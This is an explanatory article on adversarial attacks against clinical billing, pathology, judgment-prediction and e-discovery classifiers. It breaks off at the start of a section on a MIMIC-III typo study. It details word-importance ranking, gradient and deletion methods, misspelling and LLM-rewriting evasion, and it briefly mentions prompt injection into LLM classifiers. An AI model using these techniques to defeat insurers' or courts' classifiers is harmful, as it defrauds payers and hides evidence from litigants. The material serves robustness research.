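# Adversarial attacks on clinical and legal document classifiers

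## What clinical and legal document classifiers do, and who would want to mislead them

A document classifier is a model that assigns a text one or more labels from a fixed list, usually with a score for each. Hospitals use these models to suggest billing codes, insurers use them to screen claims, and law firms use them to find the relevant emails among millions. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a document that makes the classifier return a wrong label, although a competent person would still label the altered document correctly. The change may be a few misspellings, a synonym, an added sentence, or white text on a white page.

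*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, dates the first formal description of adversarial attacks to 2004, when researchers studied how spammers got past spam filters. Such attacks pad a message with innocent words or replace suspicious words with synonyms. Unlike spammers, the people who write clinical notes, bill for care and hand over documents in a lawsuit have a legitimate part in the process, and some of them have a stake in the label a classifier assigns.

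### Four documents and their labels

When a patient leaves, the hospital writes a discharge summary that records why the patient came, what the doctors found, and what they did. A human or machine coder reads it and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for records and billing. The codes are very specific. For example, V97.33XD is for a later visit by a patient who was sucked into a jet engine. One summary usually gets several codes, so a coding model makes many yes-or-no decisions about the same text.

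A pathology report describes what a pathologist saw in a tissue sample. A classifier can sort these reports by cancer type, giving each report one label. For example, it would label a report on an invasive ductal carcinoma of the left breast as breast cancer.

In judgment prediction, the document is the text of a court case, often the statement of facts, and the label is the ruling, such as "violation" or "no violation" of a right. The correct label is what the court decided, which the text alone may not determine. This makes it harder than with a tumour to say whether the old label is still correct after an edit. A lawyer would have to judge that the edit could not have changed the ruling.

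The last document is an email that might be sought in discovery, the stage of US civil litigation in which each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. Large cases involve millions of files, and software called technology-assisted review ranks them. According to *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022), lawyers mark some documents as relevant or not, a vendor trains a model on the marks, and the model scores the rest by how closely they resemble the relevant ones. The party handing over documents chooses a cut-off score, perhaps 80 percent, above which a document counts as relevant.

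### From tokens to a label

The software first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into numbers. The model combines those numbers into one raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$ on the list. Where a document can have only one label, as with the cancer type, the usual last step turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

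and the model returns the label with the largest share. Billing codes do not exclude one another, so a coding model typically puts each raw score separately through $p_k = 1/(1+e^{-z_k})$ and assigns every code whose $p_k$ passes a threshold, say 0.5.

The simplest classifiers of this sort, logistic regressions, give every word in their vocabulary a fixed weight and add the weights up. Some disclosure tools use them, while others use deep neural networks. In an invented example, a logistic regression has weights of +2.5 for "JVT" (a standards committee), +1.5 for "patent" and −0.5 for "unsubscribe", plus a starting value of −3. An email with all three words gets a raw score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62, so the model marks it relevant. If "JVT" is misspelled so that the model does not recognise it, the raw score drops to −2.0 and the probability to 0.12, although a lawyer would still call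 the email relevant. In a deep network, a word's contribution depends on its neighbours, so the weak spots are still there but are harder to see from outside.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can also classify documents. The user gives it a prompt containing the document and a list of labels, and asks it to choose one. The model generates the label as text, and the probability of the label's tokens can serve as the score. For an attacker, this is still a function from a document to a label. The one important difference is that the instruction and the document arrive in the same stream of tokens, so a sentence inside the document can work as an instruction, which makes prompt injection possible.

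### What counts as an evasion attack

Write $f$ for the finished classifier, $x$ for a document that it labels correctly, and $y$ for the correct label. An evasion attack looks for an altered document $x'$ such that

$$d(x,x') \le k, \qquad f(x') \ne y, \qquad c(x') = y.$$

The attacker changes the document but not the model. Here $d$ measures the size of that change (for text, often the number of changed words), $k$ is the largest change allowed, and $c(x')$ is the label a competent professional would give the altered document.

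A program can check the first two conditions, but the third needs human judgment, and this is where mistakes happen. For example, deleting "no" from "no evidence of malignancy" flips the model's label with a one-word change, but the correct label changes too. An experiment that counts this as a successful attack has only shown that the model classified the edited text correctly.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular label $t$, so that $f(x') = t$. Billing attacks are targeted because the attacker wants a code that pays more or a claim that is approved. When there are only two labels, such as relevant and not relevant for an email, the two kinds of attack are the same.

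In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead changes the model's training data, so the trained model is itself faulty. Guha and colleagues distinguish poisoning from adversarial examples by how the doctored document is used, so the same file can be either. It poisons the model if it is used in training, and it is an adversarial example if the trained model only has to classify it.

What an attacker can do depends largely on how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute which change to the input does the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which may include scores or only labels. Some attackers fall between these cases and have similar data or a similar model to practise on.

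The clearest medical demonstration of the difference uses pictures, not text. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained three image classifiers, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. They then attacked them with projected gradient descent, which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))\big).$$

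The gradient $\nabla_x L$ says how the model's error $L$ grows as each pixel changes, given the model's parameters $\theta$. Each step moves every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, and $\Pi$ pulls the picture back inside the set $S$ of permitted changes. After 20 steps the changes were still invisible to the eye. Accuracy on clean images had been 91.0, 94.9 and 87.6 percent, and it fell to zero on all three tasks. For the black-box version the researchers made the altered images on a separately trained model of the same design and passed them to the target. Accuracy then came out at 0.01, 15.1 and 37.9 percent. (That is a generous kind of black box, since the attacker knows the target's design.)

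These numbers do not apply to documents, because text can only change by whole characters, while a pixel's value can change very slightly. A few character changes are invisible on the page, such as adding a zero-width space or replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks like it. Otherwise, an attacker has to make changes that a reader could see but overlooks or forgives, or use text that the page layout hides.

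### Who controls the text

*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, classifies possible attackers by their knowledge of the model and their access to it. Patients rarely have direct access, but they supply some of the data, and more of it with telemedicine. They might want to keep a diagnosis off their record or move up a surgery waiting list. Doctors and nurses write the input and see the output, which gives them black-box access. Insurers may have the most money at stake, but they typically know little about the models and have limited access to them. A company that hosts the model for a hospital may be able to alter the training data or the model itself, so it would not need an evasion attack. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* adds that pharmaceutical companies might also want to influence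 a medical model's recommendations.

Of the four tasks, only billing and disclosure have obvious attackers. In judgment prediction, a party could draft its statement of facts to influence the other side's prediction software, hoping for a better settlement, but the gain is indirect because the software only forecasts what a judge will do. For pathology reports, it is hard to think of anyone who would profit from having a breast cancer report classified as lung cancer. Attack experiments on such reports are still useful because they test how badly a model can fail on slightly odd input, which ordinary typing errors produce every day.

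### Billing: the provider writes what the insurer's software reads

According to Finlayson and colleagues in the 2018 preprint, most of the data in US electronic health records exists to justify payments from insurers to hospitals and doctors, and the size of a payment often depends on specific diagnostic codes. Some providers respond with upcoding, which means billing for a related but more expensive service than the one they performed. Insurers spend millions on software and staff to catch them because fraud is so expensive. *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* cites a conservative estimate that fraud accounts for 3 percent of US health spending, or over $100 billion in 2019, and other estimates as high as 10 percent.

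The provider writes the record, and the insurer's algorithm processes the codes and, increasingly, the notes. Because payment depends on the algorithm's output, the provider has both the motive and the means to shape the input. Adversarial techniques would automate what billing staff already do by trial and error. The preprint describes the likely form of such an attack as words or codes that are each true on their own but in combination bring an unusually high payment. Insurers can also have a motive to influence the output. An insurer that must pay for surgery whenever a model confirms a diagnosis would gain from fewer confirmations.

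The best real example in the *Science* article is billing advice that providers can follow without machine learning. The website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to deny that combination. It recommended the codes for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, so every code submitted is true but the equally true code for metabolic syndrome is left out.

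Upcoding is not an evasion attack, because the codes are false and a competent reviewer who knew the facts would reject the claim. The metabolic syndrome case is harder to classify. The target is the insurer's classifier, which takes the list of codes and labels the claim "approve" or "deny". If the patient was entitled to the treatment all along, the denial was the error and the edited claim corrected it. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson, who led both papers, prefers a wider definition that covers any input crafted to influence a model, including combinations found by guess-and-check. By that standard the gaming of claims is already an adversarial attack, though he admits it is a rather boring one technically. The narrower definition is more useful for measuring a model's weakness, because it provides a right answer to compare against.

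The *Science* article also illustrates an attack on a clinical note. A hypothetical model scores a patient's risk of opioid abuse as high, but the score drops to low when someone changes "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence". The motive could be decent. In the article's example, a doctor is certain that her patient needs the drug and knows that the software will not approve it. This is an illustration, not an experiment, and the second swap is a poor one. Abuse and dependence are separate diagnoses with separate ICD codes, so a coder would not treat the two notes as the same.

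So the case about billing is based on incentives and on experiments with images. These are decent evidence that people will try to influence the software, but weak evidence of how easily a text model can be misled. Limited access is another obstacle. An attacker in a laboratory may query a model hundreds of times, whereas a billing office gets one answer per claim, and Finlayson reports that most clinicians he talks to feel they get no formal feedback on why an insurer denied a claim. A large hospital group could get around this by training its own imitation of the insurer's model on past claims and their outcomes. Finlayson knew of providers already investing in software to optimise billing, and he cites billing costs of up to $99,000 per physician per year.

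Asked whether adversarial attacks are the biggest concern for machine learning in healthcare, he answers "Nowhere close!" He ranks other problems higher, such as patient populations that differ from the training data, models that rely on accidental patterns, and discriminatory bias. He wrote about adversarial attacks because senior people at hospitals and insurers who were investing heavily in these models had generally never heard of adversarial examples.

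### Disclosure: the adversary runs the classifier

In document disclosure, the party that wants to withhold certain emails owns them, hires the vendor, trains the model and reports how well it worked, whereas in billing the person with a motive to mislead the model doesn't run it.

Guha and colleagues use a real patent case, in which the chip company Qualcomm sued its rival Broadcom, to explain what could go wrong. Broadcom replied that Qualcomm had given up its patent rights by taking part in a standards body, the Joint Video Team (JVT), and Qualcomm denied taking part. The trial revealed that Qualcomm had failed to hand over 21 emails from the JVT mailing list to one of its employees, and later searches turned up thousands more relevant documents. No classifier played a role in the case, but Guha and colleagues ask how one could have helped to hide the 21 emails.

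Evasion would mean altering the emails themselves. Someone with access to the trained model could introduce innocent-looking typos ("Unsubscribw from the JVT mailing list") and test after each one whether the model still marks the email as relevant. The typos do not have to be in the keyword. An attacker could also exploit scanning, since many legal documents pass through optical character recognition, software that turns a picture of a page into text. In the paper's demonstration, saving an email as a heavily compressed image made the software lose an entire line, and altering a few pixels as well removed almost every mention of JVT.

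The rest of the article's catalogue mostly leaves the relevant documents alone and works on the model or on the report about the model.

| What the producing party does | What it changes | Kind of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Misspells words in a relevant email, or degrades its scan | The document | Evasion |
| Teaches staff to avoid telling words | Documents not yet written | Close to evasion, but no original exists |
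| Picks a lopsided set of first examples | Training data | Training |
| Floods the files with irrelevant drafts that contain the key term | Training data | Training (poisoning) |
| Drops rare words from the model's vocabulary | Input processing | Model design |
| Trains one model for a broad and a narrow request together | Training task | Training |
| Stops the review rounds early | Amount of training or review | Training |
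| Picks software that missed similar documents in earlier cases | Choice of model | Model design |
| Reports a single overall success rate | The quality report | Validation |

The second row refers to a press report that Google trained employees not to write words such as "market" or "network effects". The paper treats this as an adversarial strategy, but the formal definition does not quite fit because there is no unaltered document to compare with. In the vocabulary row, a model that keeps only the 20,000 most frequent words turns "JVT" into an "unknown" token. This is perhaps the hardest strategy for the other side to challenge, because no document shows any trace of it and leaving out rare words is a normal design choice.

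Early stopping matters because training happens in rounds. In simple active learning, lawyers label batches of documents that the software selects, often the ones the model is least sure about, until the model performs well enough to label the rest. In continuous active learning, lawyers read the top-ranked documents in each round and stop when few relevant ones turn up. A small simulation of the first method used 1,329 irrelevant emails and two documents about the JVT, one of which served as the starting example. The model confidently misclassified the other until about the 400th round. A party that stopped before then would have missed that document without altering any text. The paper acknowledges that this was one run of a very simple model, and other systems may behave differently.

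Validating a search by its overall recall can hide poor results on the most important documents. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds, and parties often treat 70 or 75 percent as adequate. Suppose 800 technical reports and 200 emails are relevant, and the search finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. Overall recall is 75 percent, but recall on the emails, where the incriminating sentences tend to be, is only 25 percent. In *Epic v. Apple*, Epic complained that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatic iTunes email, and that counting them could lift Apple's overall recall above 75 percent even if it found only 57 percent of everything else.

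Several things limit what a producing party can get away with. Courts already punish parties for deliberately hiding evidence. One court sanctioned a party after a computer expert showed that someone had digitally removed a feature from a photograph, which is about the closest case in the article to an evasion attack. The other side can also question witnesses and demand details of the search. Agreed protocols add further checks. In the collection that Guha and colleagues maintain, the protocol from the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation requires the parties to remove duplicates, disclose how they processed the files and check the result on a sample of 3,000 documents. The order in *Epic v. Apple* keeps mass-produced emails out of the recall figure. Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is possible but narrower than one might fear, and that many attempts would be "partial attacks" that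 fail to sabotage the whole process.

That seems right for crude manipulation but a little optimistic for a handful of crucial emails. If 21 relevant emails remain hidden among a million documents, a random sample of 3,000 has only about a 6 percent chance of containing even one. Sampling catches a search that fails broadly. The main deterrents to doctoring a few emails are the threat of sanctions and the second copy that usually exists in somebody else's mailbox. A party bent on hiding something would probably prefer the training and design steps in the table, because nearly all of them can also happen by honest mistake, so a judge would struggle to establish intent.

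### How widely the tools are in use, and whether anyone has attacked one

Disclosure software is routine in large US cases. A federal magistrate judge, Andrew Peck, approved its use in 2012, dozens of court orders have followed, and the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice has a model agreement for it. Finlayson wrote in 2019 that most machine learning in healthcare was at insurance companies, where it made first-pass decisions on claims, and that many insurers were starting to process clinical notes as well. Chang and colleagues cite a survey in which 22 percent of healthcare organisations worldwide said they were in the early stage of adopting AI models and another 24 percent said they were running pilots. These figures are from 2024 or earlier, and the survey covers AI of every kind, so they don't establish how many hospitals, insurers or law firms rely on text classifiers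 in 2026.

There is little published evidence about real-world attacks, and it is dated. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in their 2019 article that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in healthcare, though cruder gaming of claims was extremely common. Guha and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the more sophisticated techniques might be "currently unused". Their real cases involve withheld files, bulk emails and misleading recall figures, not altered text that fooled a trained model. Neither work documents an evasion attack on a deployed coding or disclosure classifier, and neither can rule out one in the years since. Hidden instructions to language models, and the 2026 court filings about them, are a separate development. Research on attacks against medical coding is also sparse. The survey by Chang and colleagues collected 101 security papers on healthcare AI but lists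 only one study under evasion attacks on automated medical coding.

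## How an attack finds the words that matter

An attacker who knows the weights of a logistic regression can look up which word to misspell. A deep network has no such list of word weights, so the attacker has to measure how much the current label depends on each word in the document. Many attacks on text classifiers do this with the same simple loop, and differ mainly in how they measure a word's importance and what they replace the word with.

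### The loop

Trying every possible edit is hopeless. As Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out, a text of $W$ words with $T$ possible substitutes for each word has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. For a sentence of 20 words with five synonyms each, that is about 3.7 million billion. Attacks therefore take a shortcut:

1. Give every word an importance score and sort the words by it.
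2. Take the top word and generate candidates to replace it, such as misspellings or synonyms. Discard those that break the attack's rules on grammar or meaning.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the document, query the model, and keep the one that lowers the correct label's score most.
4. Stop if the label has flipped. If not, go on to the next word until the budget or the words run out.

This is a greedy search, because it takes the best available step each time and never goes back. A billing attack that targets one particular code uses the same loop but keeps the change that raises that code's score most.

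*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, from the documentation of TextAttack, an open-source library for such experiments, divides an attack into interchangeable parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation (how to change a word) and a search method. TextAttack's version of the DeepWordBug attack, for example, combines a ready-made greedy search with four ways of misspelling a word.

The documentation also shows how to count the results. In its example, a model misclassified 43 of 200 film reviews before any attack, so the attack skipped those. The attack changed the model's classification of 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5 percent. The model still classified 29 of the 200 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5 percent. Papers may report either figure, and the success rate excludes documents that the model misclassified before the attack.

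### Ranking by gradient

An attacker who has the model's internals can rank all the words at once. The network turns each word $w_i$ into a vector $e_i$. As with the pixels of a medical image, the attacker can compute the gradient of the model's error, or loss, $L$ with respect to that vector, and the length of this gradient can serve as the importance score:

$$I(w_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L \rVert.$$

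This says which word is sensitive but not what to replace it with. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, the origin of many gradient-guided word swaps, estimated the effect of a particular swap. If a word with vector $e_a$ gives way to one with vector $e_b$, the estimated rise in the loss is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

The attack computes this for every position and every possible substitute, then picks the swap with the largest value. It needs only one forward pass through the network to get the prediction and one backward pass to get the gradient, while testing the swaps directly would take one query per swap.

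HotFlip was first used to change letters in text, to attack models that read letter by letter. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched a model's label for a news item from "World", with 57 percent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95 percent. To find several changes that work well together, the attack uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step instead of one, so a bad early choice does less harm.

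The method was much less effective with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to be close in meaning and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words such as "the". Under those rules, one or two swaps produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2 percent of the film-review sentences that the model had classified correctly. Looser rules would have produced more examples, but also more sentences whose meaning had changed. Gradient-guided swaps are still in use, and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that the resulting texts tend to be nonsensical.

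The gradient is also an imperfect way to rank words, because it describes how the loss responds to very small changes in the input. An attack can change a pixel slightly, but replacing a word jumps from one vector to another, and the loss may behave quite differently over that distance.

### Ranking by deletion

An attacker outside the model can run a cruder test: delete a word, send the document again and see how far the score falls. If $M_y(X)$ is the model's score for the correct label $y$ on document $X$, the importance of a word $w$ is

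$$I(w) = M_y(X) - M_y(X \text{ without } w).$$

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built the attack TextFooler on this score. When the deletion alone flips the label to some other label $y'$, they add the rise in the new label's score:

$$I(w) = \big[M_y(X) - M_y(X \text{ without } w)\big] + \big[M_{y'}(X \text{ without } w) - M_{y'}(X)\big].$$

With two labels whose scores add up to one, the second bracket always equals the first, so the extra term doubles the scores of words that already ranked highest and the order stays the same. With three or more labels, the order can change. Suppose a model gives a pathology report 0.40 for breast cancer, 0.35 for lung and 0.25 for colon (invented numbers). Deleting one word changes the scores to 0.36, 0.38 and 0.26, which flips the label to lung. Deleting another changes them to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, which leaves the label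 as breast. The breast score falls by 0.04 for the first word and 0.06 for the second, so the second would rank higher on that measure alone. The extra term adds the 0.03 rise in the lung score to the first word's total, bringing it to 0.07 and ranking it above the second.

TextFooler then works down the list, skipping very common words. For each word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and drops any that have a different part of speech or make the text too different from the version before the swap. It queries the model with the rest. If any of them flip the label, the attack picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and moves to the next word.

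*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which scores each word by replacing it with an "unknown" token instead of deleting it, so the other words keep their positions. DeepWordBug also offers scores for models that read from left to right. One compares the prediction after the first $i$ words with the prediction after the first $i-1$, and another does the same from the end of the text.

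DeepWordBug's second stage is simpler than TextFooler's. It misspells the top-ranked words until it has used up a fixed allowance of letter changes, without checking after each change whether the label has flipped. The attack therefore needs only about one query per word, but it may damage more of the text than necessary. The main experiment allowed 30 letter changes. In spam emails averaging 190 words, that meant misspelling about 16 percent of the words. The news items in the same experiment averaged only 41 words, so 30 misspellings would affect nearly three quarters of the text, which any reader would notice.

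### A worked example

In this invented example, a classifier labels the facts of a case "violation" or "no violation". The facts include the sentence "Police questioned the applicant for six days without his lawyer", and the classifier gives "violation" a score of 0.81. The attacker tests three words.

| Document sent to the model | Score for "violation" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | Starting point |
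| "lawyer" deleted | 0.60 | Importance 0.21 |
| "questioned" deleted | 0.74 | Importance 0.07 |
| "days" deleted | 0.79 | Importance 0.02 |
| "lawyer" replaced with "attorney" | 0.62 | Kept, label unchanged |
| "questioned" also replaced with "interviewed" | 0.47 | Label flips |

"No violation" now scores 0.53, so the attack stops without replacing "days". The table omits the less effective synonyms. If the attacker had tried ten synonyms for each word, the last two rows would represent 20 queries.

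The second replacement lowered the score by 0.15, twice the drop measured in the deletion test. This can easily happen in a deep network. The attacker tested "questioned" while "lawyer" was still in the text, and a replacement adds a new word as well as removing the old one. The attacker could rank the words again after every change, but this would take a new round of queries each time.

The example also depends on keeping partial progress, since only the last row flips the label. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, Raj and Devi (2023) used the deletion ranking to attack classifiers of court cases, but their printed algorithm keeps a replacement only if the label has flipped. Taken literally, the algorithm would discard "attorney" at 0.62 and might never reach 0.47. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, because they built their code on TextAttack, whose greedy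 search keeps partial gains.

### How much the ranking helps

With DeepWordBug's fixed allowance of edits, the ranking makes a large difference. Gao and colleagues attacked a recurrent network, an older design that reads word by word, on eight datasets. Misspelling random words lowered its accuracy by an average of 7 percent of the original value, while misspelling the words ranked highest by the "unknown" test lowered it by 63 percent. Ranking by the size of the gradient lowered it by only 16 percent by the paper's own average, or about 21 percent after correcting one row with inconsistent numbers. This is odd because the gradient uses more information, but Gao and colleagues suspect that it is a poor measure of a word's importance.

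Yoo and colleagues found a smaller gap between ranked and random order when the search could continue through the whole text. They attacked BERT, a language model they had trained to classify Yelp reviews. The table shows the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search | Success, strict synonyms | Queries | Success, looser synonyms | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 |
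| Gradient ranking | 33.2% | 55 | 77.6% | 189 |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Greedy, all words retried at every step | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

The strict synonyms came from word vectors with a high similarity threshold. The looser ones came from HowNet, a dictionary that groups words by shared units of meaning. (Particle swarm optimisation changes a whole population of altered texts at once and combines the best ones.)

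The choice of synonyms affected the success rate far more than the ranking did. With deletion ranking, loosening the synonym rule raised the success rate from 34 to 92 percent. Switching from random order to deletion ranking added 4 points under the strict rule and about 20 under the looser one. A high success rate may therefore mostly reflect a loose definition of a synonym. Ranking also reduced the number of words changed. Under the strict rule, successful attacks changed 8.2 percent of the words in random order, 6.9 percent with deletion ranking, and 3.4 percent with the greedy search that retries every word.

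In 12 of the 15 comparisons that Yoo and colleagues count, ranking words by deleting them or replacing them with an "unknown" token worked as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. Keeping a model's internals secret is therefore weak protection against this kind of attack if the model still returns its scores. Secrecy does increase the number of queries, because an outsider needs one per word to rank the words.

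### What length changes

A greedy search that retries every remaining word at every step needs a number of queries that grows with the square of the text's length. Ranking the words first makes that number grow only in proportion to the length, so Yoo and colleagues recommend a ranking for anything longer than a few sentences.

Court cases are much longer than film reviews. In the three collections Raj and Devi used, texts average 1,619 words for the European Court of Human Rights, 3,208 for the Supreme Court of India and 5,853 for the US Supreme Court. Deletion ranking needs about one query per word, so ranking the words in an average US case would take nearly 6,000 queries before the attack changed any of them.

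Testing the synonyms takes even more queries than ranking the words. Against BERT, TextFooler used an average of 166 queries on film reviews of 20 words and 4,403 on news articles of 885 words. That is about five queries per word for the articles, only one of which went into the ranking. At that rate, an average US Supreme Court text would need around 29,000 queries, though this is a rough extrapolation from news articles. A party that runs its own disclosure software could make that many queries, but a billing office that gets one answer per claim would have to practise on an imitation of the insurer's model.

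Many models, however, don't read the whole document. BERT and similar models accept at most 512 tokens at a time. For three of their four models, Raj and Devi kept only the last 512 tokens of each case, because this gave better results. Since no token is longer than a word, such a model reads at most 32 percent of an average European case, 16 percent of an Indian one and 9 percent of a US one. Deleting a word the model doesn't read can't change the score, so that word's importance is zero. An attacker who knows about the cut-off needs to rank at most about 512 words. An attacker who doesn't know about it could find it with a few queries, by deleting large blocks from the beginning until the score changes.

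The cut-off can also slightly distort the importance scores of words that the model does read. If the attacker deletes one of these words, an earlier token moves into the start of the window. If the attacker misspells a word and it splits into several tokens, earlier text is pushed out. The measured score can therefore include the effect of this change at the edge of the window.

Raj and Devi's fourth model reads the entire case in chunks of 510 tokens, with 100 tokens shared between neighbouring chunks. A BERT-type model turns each chunk into a vector, and further layers combine the vectors into one prediction. A change anywhere in the text can therefore affect the prediction, so the attacker has to rank the full text again. Changing a word in an overlap alters two vectors, and deleting a word shifts the boundaries of all the chunks after it. The chunked model withstood the attacks better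 than the others in most tests, but its accuracy still fell sharply.

### Getting by with fewer queries, or without scores

Word-by-word ranking starts over with each new document. In *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) studied a more efficient approach that learns to predict which words will matter. They found that giving it some of the target's outputs raised the success rate and lowered the average number of queries. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) fits a logistic regression to the attacker's earlier queries, with the words as inputs and each query's success or failure as the outcome, and ranks words by their coefficients. Until there are earlier queries to use, it falls back on TextFooler's ranking. This method might suit an attacker with thousands of similar documents,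 such as a hospital's discharge summaries, because the same words keep coming up.

Deletion ranking and the method that initially falls back on it both need scores, but many systems return only a label. The attacker then usually learns nothing from deleting a single word, because the label stays the same. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a clumsy adversarial example by replacing random words with random synonyms until the label flips, then restoring as many of the original words as it can without flipping the label back.

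To improve it, the attack repeatedly picks one of the positions that differ from the original and proposes another synonym there. It estimates on the attacker's own computer how fluent the new text is and how close it stays to the original, which costs no queries, and usually sends only promising versions to the model. It also counts how often a change at each position $j$ went with a flipped label. From these counts $f(j)$ it calculates the importance

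$$A(j) = \frac{e^{f(j)}}{\sum_t e^{f(t)}}.$$

Because the counts are exponents, a position with five more flips than another gets about 150 times its weight. Guo and colleagues object to the greedy loop because it fixes one word and never revisits it, so it can miss a better combination. Their method can return to a position any number of times. They focus on small query budgets because queries cost money and a stream of nearly identical documents may expose the attacker.

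### Letting a language model propose the change

Unlike a list of synonyms, a masked language model takes account of the sentence around a word, because it is trained to fill in missing words. The attack in *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025), which targets software that rewrites prompts automatically, hides a keyword and has BERT suggest replacements in order of likelihood. As it works through the text, it compares the new version with the original, choosing a safer candidate if the two differ too much and a bolder one if they are still close. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* finds that swaps guided by a masked language model produce much more readable text than gradient-guided ones and still succeed.

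Newer attacks have a large language model rewrite the passage instead of ranking its words. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several models. One explains why the target probably chose its label, another turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth scores how close the new text is to the old. If the label hasn't flipped or the meaning has changed too much, the models try again, for up to eight rounds. The attacker sees only the target's label. With GPT-4o as both attacker and target, the attack cost about 7 cents per text and succeeded on 47 to 97 percent of texts, depending on whether the task was detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments or fake news.

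The explanation replaces the importance score, but it is a guess about the target rather than a measurement. The similarity check also depends on the quality of the model that performs it. In a simpler version without the separate explanation, the Llama model used for checking gave high similarity scores to many rewrites that contained only fragments of the original message. Some of the attacks counted as successes on spam were therefore probably not adversarial examples.

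Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, limited their attack to ten queries per text. One language model rewrote a factual claim, and another revised the first model's instructions after each failure. The target systems look up evidence and then judge whether the claim is true. The attack succeeded on 20 to 40 percent of claims against three modern systems, while word- and letter-level attacks succeeded on at most 3.9 percent. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The older attacks need scores, which the targets did not return, so the researchers had to run them on substitute models and rely on the results carrying over.

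Much of the gain came from the rewriting itself, since the success rate was still 15 to 36 percent without the model that revises the instructions. But a claim is only one or two sentences long, so ten queries can test ten versions of the entire text. A discharge summary or a judgment has many more places where a rewriting model could make a change, and it is hard to tell from a single yes-or-no answer which changes had any effect.

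## Misspelled words

An attacker can alter an important word by as little as one letter. A human reader will usually still recognise the word, but a classifier works on tokens, and the misspelling can turn the word into a different token or several tokens.

### What a wrong letter does to a token

Older neural classifiers keep a fixed list of the common words in their training documents and replace every other string with the same "unknown" token. If "hypertension" is on the list and "hypertnesion" is not, the model can't connect the two. A misspelling that appears often enough in the training notes gets its own place on the list, and the model can learn what it means. Otherwise, an attacker mainly has to choose which word to misspell. The exact typo hardly matters, because "hypertnesion", "hypertenson" and "hyperrtension" all become the unknown token and have the same effect on the score.

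BERT and most later language models use word pieces instead. BERT's tokenizer takes the longest piece on its list that matches the start of the word, then repeats this with the rest. Suppose the list contains "hypertension" and the pieces "hyper", "t", "nes" and "ion". The correct spelling then gives one token, while "hypertnesion" gives four fragments, and only "hyper" points to the right meaning. These fragments still give the model more information than an unknown token would, and the surrounding words can help. A typo near the start of a word can change every piece after it, so it may do more damage than one near the end.

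### Typos that are already there

Doctors and nurses write notes in a hurry, which, as Chang and colleagues point out, makes deliberate typos easy to hide in clinical text. Uddin and Dalianis (2014) found a spelling error rate of 7.6 percent in Swedish clinical text, after removing correct words that a program had wrongly flagged. The program had first reported 12 percent. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding typos to artificial patient records, in response to feedback from clinicians, to make the notes realistic. Each fictional member of staff was given a personal typo rate.

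People also make the same kinds of spelling errors that an attack program produces. *An efficient prototype method to identify and correct misspellings in clinical text* sorted 259 misspellings from pathology, emergency and progress notes. About half had missing letters, and most of the rest had swapped, extra or wrong letters. Only 12 combined several errors. An attack that makes one such error per word is therefore hard to detect from the kind of typo alone, although the number and position of the typos may still reveal it.

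### Thirty typos in a discharge summary

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, Raja and Tuwani (2020) tested how deliberate typos affect a billing-code model. They used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from critical care patients at a Boston hospital. Human coders had assigned each summary several codes from ICD-9, an older edition of the International Classification of Diseases.

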